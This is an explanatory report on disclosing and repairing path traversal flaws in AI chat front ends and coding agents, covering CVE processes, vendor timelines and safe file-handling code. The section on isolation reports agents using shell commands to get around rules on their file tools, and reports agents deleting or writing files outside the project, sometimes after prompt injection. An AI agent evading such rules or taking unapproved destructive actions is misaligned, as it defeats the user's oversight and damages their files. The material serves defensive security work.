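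To limit spam, GitHub lets one person send 5 reports a day to a single project and 25 a day in total. By default, a project accepts only 10 reports a day from everyone combined, so other people's reports can use up the limit before a genuine one arrives. The finder should try again when the 24-hour period ends rather than post the flaw in public.

When the fix is out, the maintainers publish the advisory. GitHub may use its details to warn developers about the vulnerable package through its alert service, Dependabot. The package name has to match the one in the registry, such as PyPI, or the alert may never reach the people who installed it. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, if the advisory gives no fixed version, users get an alert without a safe version to install. Maintainers who don't plan a fix should say so and describe how users can protect themselves.

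### Who assigns CVE numbers

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers. There are more than 530 of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), including GitHub and Microsoft. MITRE manages the CVE programme and CISA oversees it.

Each CNA has a scope, which may be its own products or the flaws that its researchers find. CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* give the first opportunity to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker. If it doesn't assign a number, another CNA with a suitable scope can. In practice the choices are these:

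- If the maker is a CNA, the finder asks the maker.
- If the project is on GitHub and no other CNA covers it, someone with administrator rights to the draft advisory can request a number from GitHub.
- If neither applies, MITRE acts as a last resort. It prefers a request from the maker, but accepts one from the finder if the maker refuses or doesn't respond.

A finder may also work for a CNA. KoreLogic is one, and it numbered its own Open WebUI finding.

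GitHub says in its documentation that it usually reviews a request within 72 hours, but in 2026 it often took much longer. On the oss-security mailing list in June, Brabandt (2026) reported waiting up to three weeks, and in November Open WebUI put the wait at about four weeks or more.

These delays contributed to a dispute between Open WebUI and VulnCheck, which is also a CNA. Open WebUI published 19 advisories in late September 2026 while its requests to GitHub were pending. On 12 October VulnCheck published its own CVE records for all 19, and GitHub then declined the project's requests as duplicates. Open WebUI says VulnCheck did not contact the project first and credited the wrong people in 16 of the records until the project objected. Copies of the records entered GitHub's advisory database without a package name or version range, so they never triggered a Dependabot alert. VulnCheck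 may see this differently, and Open WebUI acknowledges that GitHub agrees with VulnCheck on how to read the rules on scope.

Open WebUI now releases the fix, waits for GitHub to assign the flaw a number, and only then publishes the advisory. This makes the advisory more complete, but the repaired code is public for about a month beforehand. During that time, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while an operator may not know that the update fixes a security flaw. Operators of Open WebUI should install new releases promptly, without waiting for an advisory.

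### Three timelines in days

In this table, each count starts on the day of the first detailed report to that vendor.

| Report | Acknowledged | Fix released | Details public |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoreLogic to Open WebUI, 2024 | no date given | day 22 | day 148 |
| Cymulate to Anthropic, 2025 | day 32 | day 93 | no date given |
| Wiz to Google, 2026 | same day | day 85 | day 132 |
| Wiz to Amazon Web Services (AWS), 2026 | day 1 | day 83 | day 125 |
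| Wiz to Cursor, 2026 | day 3 | day 98 | day 131 |
| Wiz to Augment, 2026 | day 12 | none before publication | day 146 |
| Wiz to Cognition (Windsurf), 2026 | day 113 | none before publication | day 128 |
| Wiz to Anthropic, 2026 | day 1, rejected | disputed | day 144 |

**KoreLogic and Open WebUI.** The timeline in KoreLogic's *Open WebUI Arbitrary File Upload + Path Traversal* (2024) starts on 5 March 2024, when the company emailed to ask for a secure contact. It sent the details and a patch through GitHub's form on 12 March. The next entry is 20 days later, when KoreLogic opened a public discussion to ask for an update. The maintainer merged the patch that same day and released the fixed version two days after that. KoreLogic seems to have spent most of the 22 days between report and release waiting for somebody to look at the report, and its public question, which didn't reveal the flaw,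 may have ended the wait.

KoreLogic held back the details for another 126 days. Operators had time to update but little reason to hurry. The release notes, Open WebUI's *open-webui/open-webui v0.1.117* (2024), cover the fix in one line about "necessary security patches", below entries on PDF downloads and an improved Dutch translation. Operators couldn't tell from this which feature was vulnerable or how urgent the update was.

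Beber, who works for the security company Cymulate, reported the filesystem MCP server's prefix and link flaws to Anthropic on 30 March 2025, the day he found them. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released the fix on 1 July. GitHub advises maintainers to acknowledge a report as soon as possible, even if nobody is free to work on it. A finder who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether the vendor is slow or never saw the report.

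In February and March 2026, the security company Wiz reported a link-following flaw to the makers of six coding assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how the approval prompt could name a symbolic link instead of the file it pointed to. Google, AWS and Cursor took 83 to 98 days to release fixes. Augment and Cognition acknowledged the report but had sent no further update when Wiz published on 8 July.

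Augment's silence was worse than Cognition's, because Augment had 134 days between its acknowledgement and publication, while Cognition had 15. But Cognition took 113 days to acknowledge the report, so its users had waited nearly as long.

Wiz published while two of the products still had no announced fix, which helps attackers as well as users. Waiting longer would have protected users less than it seems, because Cursor had published its CVE on 5 June and anyone who read it could try the same idea on the other assistants. When several products have the same flaw, the first public fix gives the other vendors less time to release theirs safely, so a finder should tell all the vendors when that first fix is due.

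A strict 90-day deadline would have expired three days before the fix for the filesystem server and eight days before the fix for Cursor. A finder who can see that a fix is nearly ready usually does more good by waiting for it.

### One flaw with two CVE numbers

KoreLogic published CVE-2024-6707 for Open WebUI's attachment flaw on 7 August 2024. GitHub published CVE-2026-44566 for the same flaw on 15 May 2026, about 21 months later. The newer advisory, which OSV republishes, reprints KoreLogic's report of 12 March 2024, including its "CONFIDENTIAL" heading, the names of the people who found the flaw, and the faulty code.

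KoreLogic had sent that report through GitHub's form, which creates a proposed advisory. Someone on the project probably published it two years later and requested a CVE number without noticing that the flaw already had one. Neither record mentions the other. According to the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, a common cause of duplicate numbers is two CNAs assigning them without talking to each other.

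They also disagree about which versions have the flaw. CVE Program's *Open WebUI Arbitrary File Upload + Path Traversal* (2024), the older record, lists only 0.1.105, the version that KoreLogic tested, and treats every other version as unaffected. The fixed version, 0.1.117, appears in KoreLogic's advisory but not in the record. CVE Program's *Open WebUI* (2026), the newer record, covers everything before 0.1.124. An operator who looked up an installed version would get these answers:

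| Installed version | CVE-2024-6707, read literally | KoreLogic's advisory | CVE-2026-44566 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.105 | affected | affected | affected |
| 0.1.110 | not affected | affected | affected |
| 0.1.120 | not affected | fixed | affected |
| 0.1.124 | not affected | fixed | fixed |

The second row is the dangerous one, because a scanner that relied on the older record would report a vulnerable version as safe. The third row is probably a false alarm, because KoreLogic wrote the patch and named the release that contained it.

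The disagreement carried over into scanner databases. Checkmarx lists the older number with 0.1.117 as the fixed version. Snyk's *Arbitrary File Upload Affecting open-webui package, versions [,0.1.124)* (2026) lists the newer one with 0.1.124, marks it "New" and dates the disclosure to 8 May 2026. In July 2026 the flaw was given another identifier, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2717*.

CISA's triage entries for the two numbers differ. The older entry records a public demonstration of the attack and a "total" technical impact. The newer entry records no exploitation and a "partial" impact, although its only reference is an advisory containing the same demonstration. An organisation that ranks its updates by these fields would therefore give the same flaw two different priorities.

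An operator should treat the two numbers as one flaw and record them together, so that closing one ticket doesn't leave the other open. Version 0.1.124 or later satisfies both records, but other file-handling flaws in Open WebUI were fixed much later, so the current release is the sensible choice. Someone who must stay on a version between 0.1.117 and 0.1.123 can use a marker test to check whether this feature is vulnerable.

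A new CVE number doesn't prove that a flaw is new. Before reacting to one, it helps to compare the finder, feature and report date with those in older records. If a database gives no fixed version, the advisory itself may list one.

### Records that somebody has withdrawn

A CNA can also reject a CVE it has published, for instance because the report described no real flaw. This is rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted about 40,000 CVE records labelled 2025, of which 85 were rejected after publication.

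Open WebUI alone lists 26 rejected CVEs from several years. The project contests records unusually hard, so the number may reflect its persistence as well as the quality of the reports. One of the rejected CVEs, *CVE-2024-7033*, concerned a reported file write. Its CNA published the record in March 2025 and withdrew it 483 days later. The project had considered the report out of scope, probably because the severity vector rated the privileges required as high and Open WebUI treats administrators as trusted, with full control of the system.

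Other databases often still list a CVE as active after it has been withdrawn. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* (2026) reports a check of all 26 rejected CVEs on 30 October. Positive Technologies showed all of them as active, Vulmon showed 20 and SentinelOne 9, while Rapid7 correctly marked them all as rejected. The project has an interest in this, but anyone can look up a CVE number at cve.org, where the official record shows whether it is published or rejected.

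### When the vendor says it is not a flaw

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report about Claude Code within a day and closed it as "Informative", the same status it first gave Cyata's report on the Git server. The company said the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. People who start Claude Code in a folder have to confirm that they trust the folder. In Wiz's scenario, the user had done so and then approved the edit.

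Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. If Anna approves an edit to a settings file in her project, but the edit actually changes a file in her home folder, she hasn't agreed to that change. Wiz also pointed out that Google, AWS and Cursor had treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for a tool that asks the user once to trust a folder and then acts freely, since the user has knowingly accepted the risk. It is weaker for a tool that also asks before each edit. Those later prompts are useful only because trusting a folder doesn't mean agreeing to everything that might happen there, and users can't answer them properly if the wrong file is shown.

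Accounts also differ on when Anthropic added a warning about links. On 7 July 2026 Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, after an internal review. ITPro places it around the time Wiz revealed its findings. Anthropic made the change and its statement is more precise, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the one it tested, so the warning may not have appeared in every case. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files, so Claude Code users should have at least that version.

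Whether a flaw is labeled a vulnerability matters even to people who never read the argument over the label. AWS and Cursor issued CVE numbers, so companies can use a scanner to find developers' old copies of the affected tools. Wiz lists no CVE for Claude Code, so a company that relies on a scanner would not learn that an older copy lacks the warning.

A finder who disagrees with a rejection can send new evidence, as Cyata did successfully with its second report to Anthropic. Open WebUI also promises to reassess a closed report when it receives new information. The finder should read the vendor's threat model and show which security boundary the flaw crosses and whom it harms. Under Open WebUI's policy, a flaw that lets users damage only their own data is a bug, not a vulnerability.

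A finder can also ask a different CNA for a CVE number. This can be justified when a vendor ignores a real flaw, but it often antagonises the vendor. Open WebUI may bar finders who do this after it has closed their report, and it asks the CVE Program to reject the record.

### Legal duties in the EU since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty covers software supplied commercially in the EU, including products already on the market before that date. Manufacturers report through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team.

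Suppose a company sells a chat front end that customers install themselves. At 9:00 on a Monday it obtains reliable evidence that attackers are using a path traversal flaw in the upload feature. These are its deadlines:

| What the company sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 9:00 on Tuesday (24 hours) |
| Fuller notification, with the general nature of the flaw and any measures taken | 9:00 on Thursday (72 hours) |
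| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

The company must also inform affected users and tell them how they can reduce the risk. Severe security incidents that affect the product have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the notification.

A private report from a researcher doesn't trigger this deadline, because nobody has attacked anyone. Neither KoreLogic's marker file nor Wiz's tests would have triggered it. An attack like the one on Langflow in May 2026 probably would, if it happened now to a product the Act covers. The vendor would then have to notify the authorities within a day, whatever publication date it had agreed with a researcher.

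The Act doesn't cover free software developed outside any commercial activity, and it has lighter rules for foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects. It also generally doesn't cover a chat service used only through a website, unless the service is part of a product. The Act's wider requirements for handling vulnerabilities, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, apply from December 2027.

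### How AI changed the number of reports

Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Requests to GitHub for CVE numbers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. GitHub published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories that month and still fell behind.

GitHub's figures don't show how many of these reports came from AI, so the best evidence comes from the people who handle them. Madison Ficorilli, who leads the team behind GitHub's advisory database, told a conference in August that the first four months of 2026 had been full of inaccurate AI-generated reports. According to Cybersecurity Dive, most reports became valid as the models improved. But the bad ones also became more convincing, and a maintainer may now find it quicker to "fix" a doubtful flaw than to work out whether it exists.

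GitHub says it granted between 91% and 94% of CVE requests throughout the surge, and takes this as a sign that the quality of requests held up. This is little evidence of the quality of the reports that maintainers receive. Only someone with administrator rights to an advisory can request a CVE number from GitHub, so a maintainer has normally filtered out the worst reports before GitHub receives a request.

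Projects have responded to AI-generated reports in different ways. GitHub's form now has a box for disclosing that AI helped find the flaw or write the report. Open WebUI requires this disclosure but handles those reports like any others. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the cURL project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, moved its bounty programme from the HackerOne platform to GitHub and then back again in February 2026. GitHub split its own bounty programme in July between invited researchers and the general public. The invited researchers earn three to four times as much per report, according to TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

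The CVE Program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, so they can assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. This could reduce GitHub's workload somewhat, but two more organisations now have to check whether a flaw already has a number.

The most useful step for someone who used a model to find a path traversal flaw is to run the marker test by hand before reporting it. Most of the AI-filtered reports in Trend Micro's sweep were not real flaws, and sending such reports unchecked leaves the maintainer to test them. A maintainer can confirm a flaw much faster if the report shows a marker file in the wrong place, the line of code that put it there and the exact version.

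## Repairing a flaw and proving the repair

The most dependable repair is to stop building paths from text that someone else supplied. Features that have to accept a path need a containment check, ideally one that the operating system performs while it opens the file. Developers can also limit the damage from flaws they haven't found yet.

### Store files under names that the server generates

An upload feature rarely needs the sender's file name on disk. The advice in OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, is to replace it with a name that the application generates. In Python, that could look like this:

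```python
file_id = uuid.uuid4().hex                  # random, chosen by the server
path = os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, file_id)    # contains no text from the request
files.insert(id=file_id, owner=user.id, original_name=upload.filename)
```

If someone uploads a file called `../menu.txt`, the server stores that name as harmless text in a database column. When a user wants a file back, the browser sends the file's identifier. The server finds the matching record, confirms that the user may read the file and builds the path from the record. It shouldn't put the identifier from the request straight into a path, because an attacker could send `..` as the identifier.

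The original name can cause trouble again later. If Anna exports all her files as a ZIP archive, the export feature will probably use the original names inside it, so it needs its own check on those names. A server that must keep a file extension can inspect the file's contents and pick an extension from its own short list instead of trusting the original one.

The same approach works for saved chats, profile pictures and templates. The server still needs its ownership and type checks.

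### Check the path when a feature has to accept one

A coding assistant can't work with random identifiers, because the user and the model both need to refer to `docs/plan.md` by name. Its file tools therefore need a containment check. This one is for Python 3.14 or later:

```python
ROOT = os.path.realpath("/srv/chat/uploads", strict=True)  # resolved at startup

def resolve_inside(name):
    joined = os.path.join(ROOT, name)       # an absolute name replaces ROOT
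    real = os.path.realpath(joined, strict=os.path.ALLOW_MISSING)  # follows links
    if real == ROOT:                        # the folder itself
        raise PermissionError("path not permitted")
    if os.path.commonpath([ROOT, real]) != ROOT:    # compares whole components
        raise PermissionError("path not permitted")
    return real                             # the caller must open this path
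```

`commonpath` returns the longest path that its arguments share, counted in whole components. If `real` is inside the allowed folder, the shared part is the folder's own path. Suppose again that `uploads` contains a link called `shared`, which points to `/srv/common`, and that a folder called `uploads-old` stands next to it:

| Name supplied | `real` | Shared part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
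| `drafts/../notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads` | accepted |
| `../uploads-old/notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads-old/notes.txt` | `/srv/chat` | refused |
| `shared/logo.txt` | `/srv/common/logo.txt` | `/srv` | refused |

The function has no `try` block, so any error except a missing file ends the request. On a Python version without `ALLOW_MISSING`, a program can resolve the parent folder in strict mode, check it, and create the file in a mode that fails if the name is taken.

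Every decoding step has to come before this function. MITRE also tells developers not to let a program decode the same input twice, because the second decoding can turn an approved name into a dangerous one.

Copying a check from the web without testing it is risky. A coding guideline on OpenDev, which hosts open-source projects, includes a Python function meant to prevent path traversal. The function resolves the path and then uses `startswith` to compare it with the folder's path, but the folder's path has no separator at the end, so the function would accept the second name in the table.

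### Let the operating system check while it opens the file

An attacker who can change the folder can still swap in a link after `resolve_inside` returns and before the program opens the path. To prevent this, the program has to pass the folder and the name to the operating system together, so that the system checks and opens the path in one operation.

Linux has offered this since version 5.6, through a system call named `openat2`. The program opens the allowed folder once and keeps the resulting handle, `dirfd`. It then opens each file relative to that handle:

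```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags = O_RDONLY,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, dirfd, name, &how, sizeof(how));
```

According to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the kernel check each step as it follows the path and stop if a step leads outside the folder. If an attacker replaces `notes.txt` with a link to a private file outside the folder just before the call, the kernel still refuses to follow the link, because it doesn't rely on an earlier check that could be out of date.

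This rule is stricter than the Python function. The path `../uploads/notes.txt` leaves the folder and comes back, so its canonical path is inside, but `openat2` rejects it at the first step. It also rejects every absolute symbolic link, even one whose target is inside the folder. The other option in the code, `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`, blocks the link-like objects that Linux keeps in `/proc`, some of which can lead out of a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks those too, but this may change, according to the Linux manual.

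The program needs to handle two errors. `EXDEV` means the path led outside the folder. `EAGAIN` means the kernel couldn't determine whether a `..` had escaped, perhaps because someone was moving directories at the time. The program may retry after `EAGAIN`, but it should refuse after a few attempts. On an older kernel that lacks the call, falling back to an ordinary `open` would bring the gap back.

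Go's standard library offers similar protection. Since version 1.24, `os.OpenRoot` opens a folder, and methods such as `root.Open(name)` refuse any name or link that leads outside it. Neil suggests looking for places where a program calls `filepath.Join` to combine a fixed folder with a name from outside the program, since these should probably use `os.Root` instead. A command-line program that writes to a location its user typed in should not use `os.Root`, because the user is entitled to choose any location.

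Node.js has no function for opening a file relative to a folder handle, so even Go's `os.Root` is still vulnerable to the race when it runs on Node.js. A JavaScript file tool can check the file after opening it, as OpenClaw now does, or run in a container that holds no sensitive files beyond those the tool is meant to access.

Neither mechanism detects hard links. According to a comment in Go's source code, `os.Root` also doesn't block device files or bind mounts, which attach one folder inside another. Ordinary users can't create bind mounts, so they matter mainly when an administrator has set one up in the allowed folder.

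`os.Root` has also had flaws. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes one from July 2026 that let `os.Root` on Unix systems follow a link out of the folder if the path ended in a link followed by a slash. Go 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fix it. The Go developers had earlier fixed a race in directory listings that could reveal the size and modification time of files outside the folder. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* covers another race, in the function that changes a file's permissions. These flaws are narrower than the ones `os.Root` prevents, so it is still the better choice. Go compiles its library into each program, so developers have to rebuild the front end with a newer Go version to get the fixes.

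### Unpack archives safely in Python

Python's `tarfile` module can check each member of a TAR archive with an extraction filter before writing it. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, the `data` filter resolves each member's destination and rejects members that would end up outside the chosen folder. It also rejects device files and any link that is absolute or leads outside the folder. `data` has been the default since Python 3.14. Earlier versions extract members without these checks unless the caller passes a filter, so always passing `filter="data"` is safest.

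According to the same documentation, even this filter doesn't make it safe to extract an untrusted archive without inspecting it first. In June 2025, Python's developers announced five flaws in the `tarfile` module, in a notice that Coopersmith (2025) forwarded as *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*. The worst, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files anywhere the process could, even with the `data` filter on.

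That notice included a short workaround for people who couldn't upgrade, which was also flawed. It was meant to reject links with `..` in their targets, but it called `islnk()`, which recognises only hard links, so it skipped all symbolic links. It also split each target only at the last slash, so it could miss a `..` further left. The developers later replaced the workaround.

One of the 2025 repairs was incomplete (CVE-2026-11940). A year later, Ulbrych (2026) announced the remaining flaw in *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory*. It involved a hard link that refers to a symbolic link. The module checked the symbolic link at its stored location in the archive, then recreated it closer to the top of the folder tree, where a relative link points to a different place. In `drafts/old`, the target `../notes` leads to `drafts/notes`, but in the top folder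 it leads outside the destination folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-11940* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 3.14.7, 3.13.15, 3.12.14, 3.11.16 and 3.10.21.

Two more bypasses became public the same summer. Ulbrych (2026) describes one in *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*. It used links with empty or directory-like names to redirect later archive members (CVE-2026-7774). The other needed no links (CVE-2026-19672). The module checked the resolved path but created folders from the unresolved name in the archive, according to the explanation Coopersmith (2026) forwards in *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows creation of directories outside the destination*. A name that left the destination and came back could therefore leave empty folders outside it. For the same reason, the caller of `resolve_inside` must use the path that the function returns.

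Most skills and document collections don't need links, so a front end can refuse them altogether:

```python
with tarfile.open(archive) as tar, tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
    members = tar.getmembers()
    if not all(m.isreg() or m.isdir() for m in members):
        raise ValueError("links and special files are not allowed")
    if len(members) > MAX_FILES or sum(m.size for m in members) > MAX_BYTES:
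        raise ValueError("archive is too large")
    tar.extractall(folder, members=members, filter="data")
    store_files(folder)         # inspects the files, then moves them
```

This would have stopped all three 2026 bypasses. Two of them need links, and the third requires the attacker to put the destination folder's name in the archive, but `TemporaryDirectory` picks a random name. Python also deletes the temporary folder if extraction fails halfway, whereas `extractall` leaves a partly unpacked archive behind.

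The code doesn't fully prevent an archive from using up the server's resources, because listing the members of a compressed archive already takes processing time. The Python documentation recommends limiting disk, memory and processor use from outside the program.

### Limit what an attacker can reach

The following measures reduce what the server process can read and change, so a path traversal flaw that the developers missed does less harm. None of them repairs the flaw itself.

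| Measure | What it protects | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account without administrator rights | system files and other accounts' private files | reading, changing or deleting the front end's own data |
| Read-only program and system files | the front end's code, libraries and startup scripts | any reading, and writes to the data folder |
| A container with only the needed folder mounted | the rest of the machine's disk | access to everything in that folder, including other customers' uploads |
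| Keys in a separate service that makes the calls to the model provider | the keys themselves | use of that service by an attacker who can run code in the front end |

Moving a key from a configuration file to an environment variable adds little protection, because a file-read flaw usually exposes both. The measure in the last row avoids this because the key never enters the front end's process. An operator can also combine the measures. For example, on a server with a read-only system and a writable data folder, an upload flaw can still overwrite the chat database but can't replace the program that reads it.

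Isolation is harder for coding agents because they often need files outside the project folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the guardrails in six coding agents. Docker and Bubblewrap limit a program's view of the disk and fix that view when the program starts. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a running program add restrictions but never remove them. With all three, if a build needs a folder the user didn't anticipate, the user has to restart the agent's command with different settings.

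Many agents offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. Users who see that offer often enough may turn the sandbox off. Even when it is on, the sandbox can't protect the files inside it.

Many agents can also run shell commands, which aren't subject to the path checks in a file tool. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent could use the shell to get around a rule on its built-in tools, such as by printing a file that the read tool had blocked. Even a perfect repair to `read_file` therefore protects little if the agent can run any command with the same permissions.

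### A file system that holds back an agent's changes

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub issues. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. Among those 207 cases, 44% involved unwanted writing, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents damage files. Attackers cause only part of the problem, since prompt injection was a factor in 21 of the 290 reports, while in 130 the model simply took a wrong action.

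Zhong and colleagues argue that neither the user nor the agent can tell from a command what it will do to the disk. They propose YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one. It handles reads and writes differently because people can reverse a change but not the leak of a secret.

YoloFS puts an agent's file changes in a holding area. Suppose Anna's agent runs a build script that deletes `notes.txt` and edits a settings file in her home folder. YoloFS records in a table that `notes.txt` is absent and saves the edited settings file as a separate copy. Both changes appear on the disk the agent sees, but the real files stay the same. The agent can't commit the changes itself, so Anna reviews the list at the end and either commits or discards them.

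YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. An agent that notices an unwanted deletion can return to the previous snapshot and try something else.

Anna controls reading by setting rules on paths. A rule for a folder covers everything below it unless a more specific rule applies. If a command tries to open a file under an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the command and shows her the path. Her answer can become a permanent rule. The rule applies to every program the agent runs, so the agent can't get around it by switching commands.

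To test the snapshots, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as a code formatter, secretly destroyed files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of them and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. Those changes were still in the holding area, so a user could reject them.

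A second test used 112 routine file tasks and counted how often the user had to respond:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Responses per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions in Claude Code, though Codex did equally well by running commands in a sandbox first. The 11 destructive projects had at most 41 lines of code each, which makes damage easy to spot. All the models are older than today's. The design moves much of the user's work to the final review, and the study doesn't show whether people read a list of 200 changed files more carefully than they read approval prompts.

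YoloFS covers the whole disk, so if a path traversal flaw let a file tool write outside its folder, the change would wait for review. This works only for programs that the user starts through YoloFS, so a separately started MCP server would still write to the real disk. The default rules also allow everything inside the project, so a secret stored there remains readable.

### How often models repair such flaws correctly

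Many developers will ask a model to write the repair. Ma and colleagues tested this on the 116 flaws in their collection, LiLCVE, by combining five repair programs with four models and giving each combination one attempt per flaw. A patch counted as correct only if the program still built, every attack in the tests failed and the ordinary features still worked.

On average, the combinations correctly repaired about 37% of the 75 ordinary flaws, the group in which path traversal is common, and 26% of the 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model's output. The best result for ordinary flaws was 60%. One of the four models was GPT-4o, from 2024, and without it the average for ordinary flaws rises to about 42%. Current models probably do better still. Ma and colleagues don't give a separate figure for path traversal.

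The developers' own patches for the ordinary flaws changed a median of 14 lines, so the size of the task does not explain the low rates. Of 571 failed attempts on the other 41 flaws, 219 (38%) kept the program working but left at least one attack open, and another 120 (21%) stopped the attacks but broke a feature.

One of these failures involved a file-handling flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data (CVE-2024-12911). LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and a command in such a query could create a file anywhere on the disk. The repair program blocked queries that contained certain words, including "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries about a column with that word in its name. LlamaIndex's developers instead made the database block the action itself. A filter that looks for `..` in file names similarly rejects harmless names that contain it.

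### When a repair is finished

A patch that stops the reported attack may still leave others open, so someone other than the patch's author should check it against this list before the project publishes it.

1. A test fails on the last affected version and passes on the repaired one. A test that passes on both has probably never reached the flaw. Ma and colleagues applied this rule to every attack in their collection and added variants of each, because a patch may block only the exact request in the report.

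2. Ordinary use still works. The tests should create a new file, open a name with two dots in the middle, such as `notes..txt`, and follow a link that stays inside the folder if the feature allows links. If a check blocks normal work, somebody will eventually weaken it.

3. Somebody has searched for every function that does the same job. OpenClaw repaired two functions and missed two others in the same source file. Python had a milder case: `extract`, which unpacks a single member, didn't apply the caller's filter properly to hard links, so files could end up with an unexpected owner (CVE-2026-4360). The notice is Viktorin (2026), *Tarfile.extract doesn't fully respect filter parameter*.

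4. The tests have run on every platform that the project supports. Coopersmith (2026), in *shutil.unpack_archive() doesn't check for Windows absolute paths in ZIPs*, forwards a notice about a flaw that exists only on Windows, where a path can start with a drive letter (CVE-2026-3087). The empty folders that `tarfile` created outside its destination appeared only on other systems, because Windows removes each `..` before the path reaches the disk.

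5. The advisory gives the affected versions and the first fixed one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), on the link flaw in the filesystem MCP server, does this well. People who get their software from a Linux distribution need to check there too. In Debian's *CVE-2026-19672*, the tracker page for the empty-folder flaw, the packages for Python 3.14 and 3.15 have the fix, but those for 3.11 and 3.13 are still marked as unfixed.
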